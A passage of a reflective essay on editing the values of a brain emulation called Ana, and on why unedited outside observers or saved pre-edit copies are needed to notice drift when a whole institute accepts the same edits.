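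This check is also no use when an edit is meant to change what someone cares about. If a man asks engineers to remove an old grudge, he is asking them to edit the feeling he would otherwise use to judge the result. He can still consent beforehand and explain, while he has the grudge, why he wants to be rid of it.

Outside observers have an advantage because the edit didn't change them. The engineers should rely on Ana's sister and colleagues more for reports of what she does than for judgments about whether she has improved, as with the spouses in Brisbane. Observers who could inspect the emulation directly would depend less on impressions, but they would need to know which of its connections matter to an attachment.

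Some people in forum debates about emulation have suggested that a large and diverse society would correct any individual whose values went badly wrong, which could work if only a few of its members had undergone the edits. If every researcher at Ana's institute had accepted the same fourteen edits, her colleagues would also have lost about half their concern for their families, and she would seem normal to them. To notice the change, the institute would need to ask unedited people or start some of the copies it saved before the first edit.
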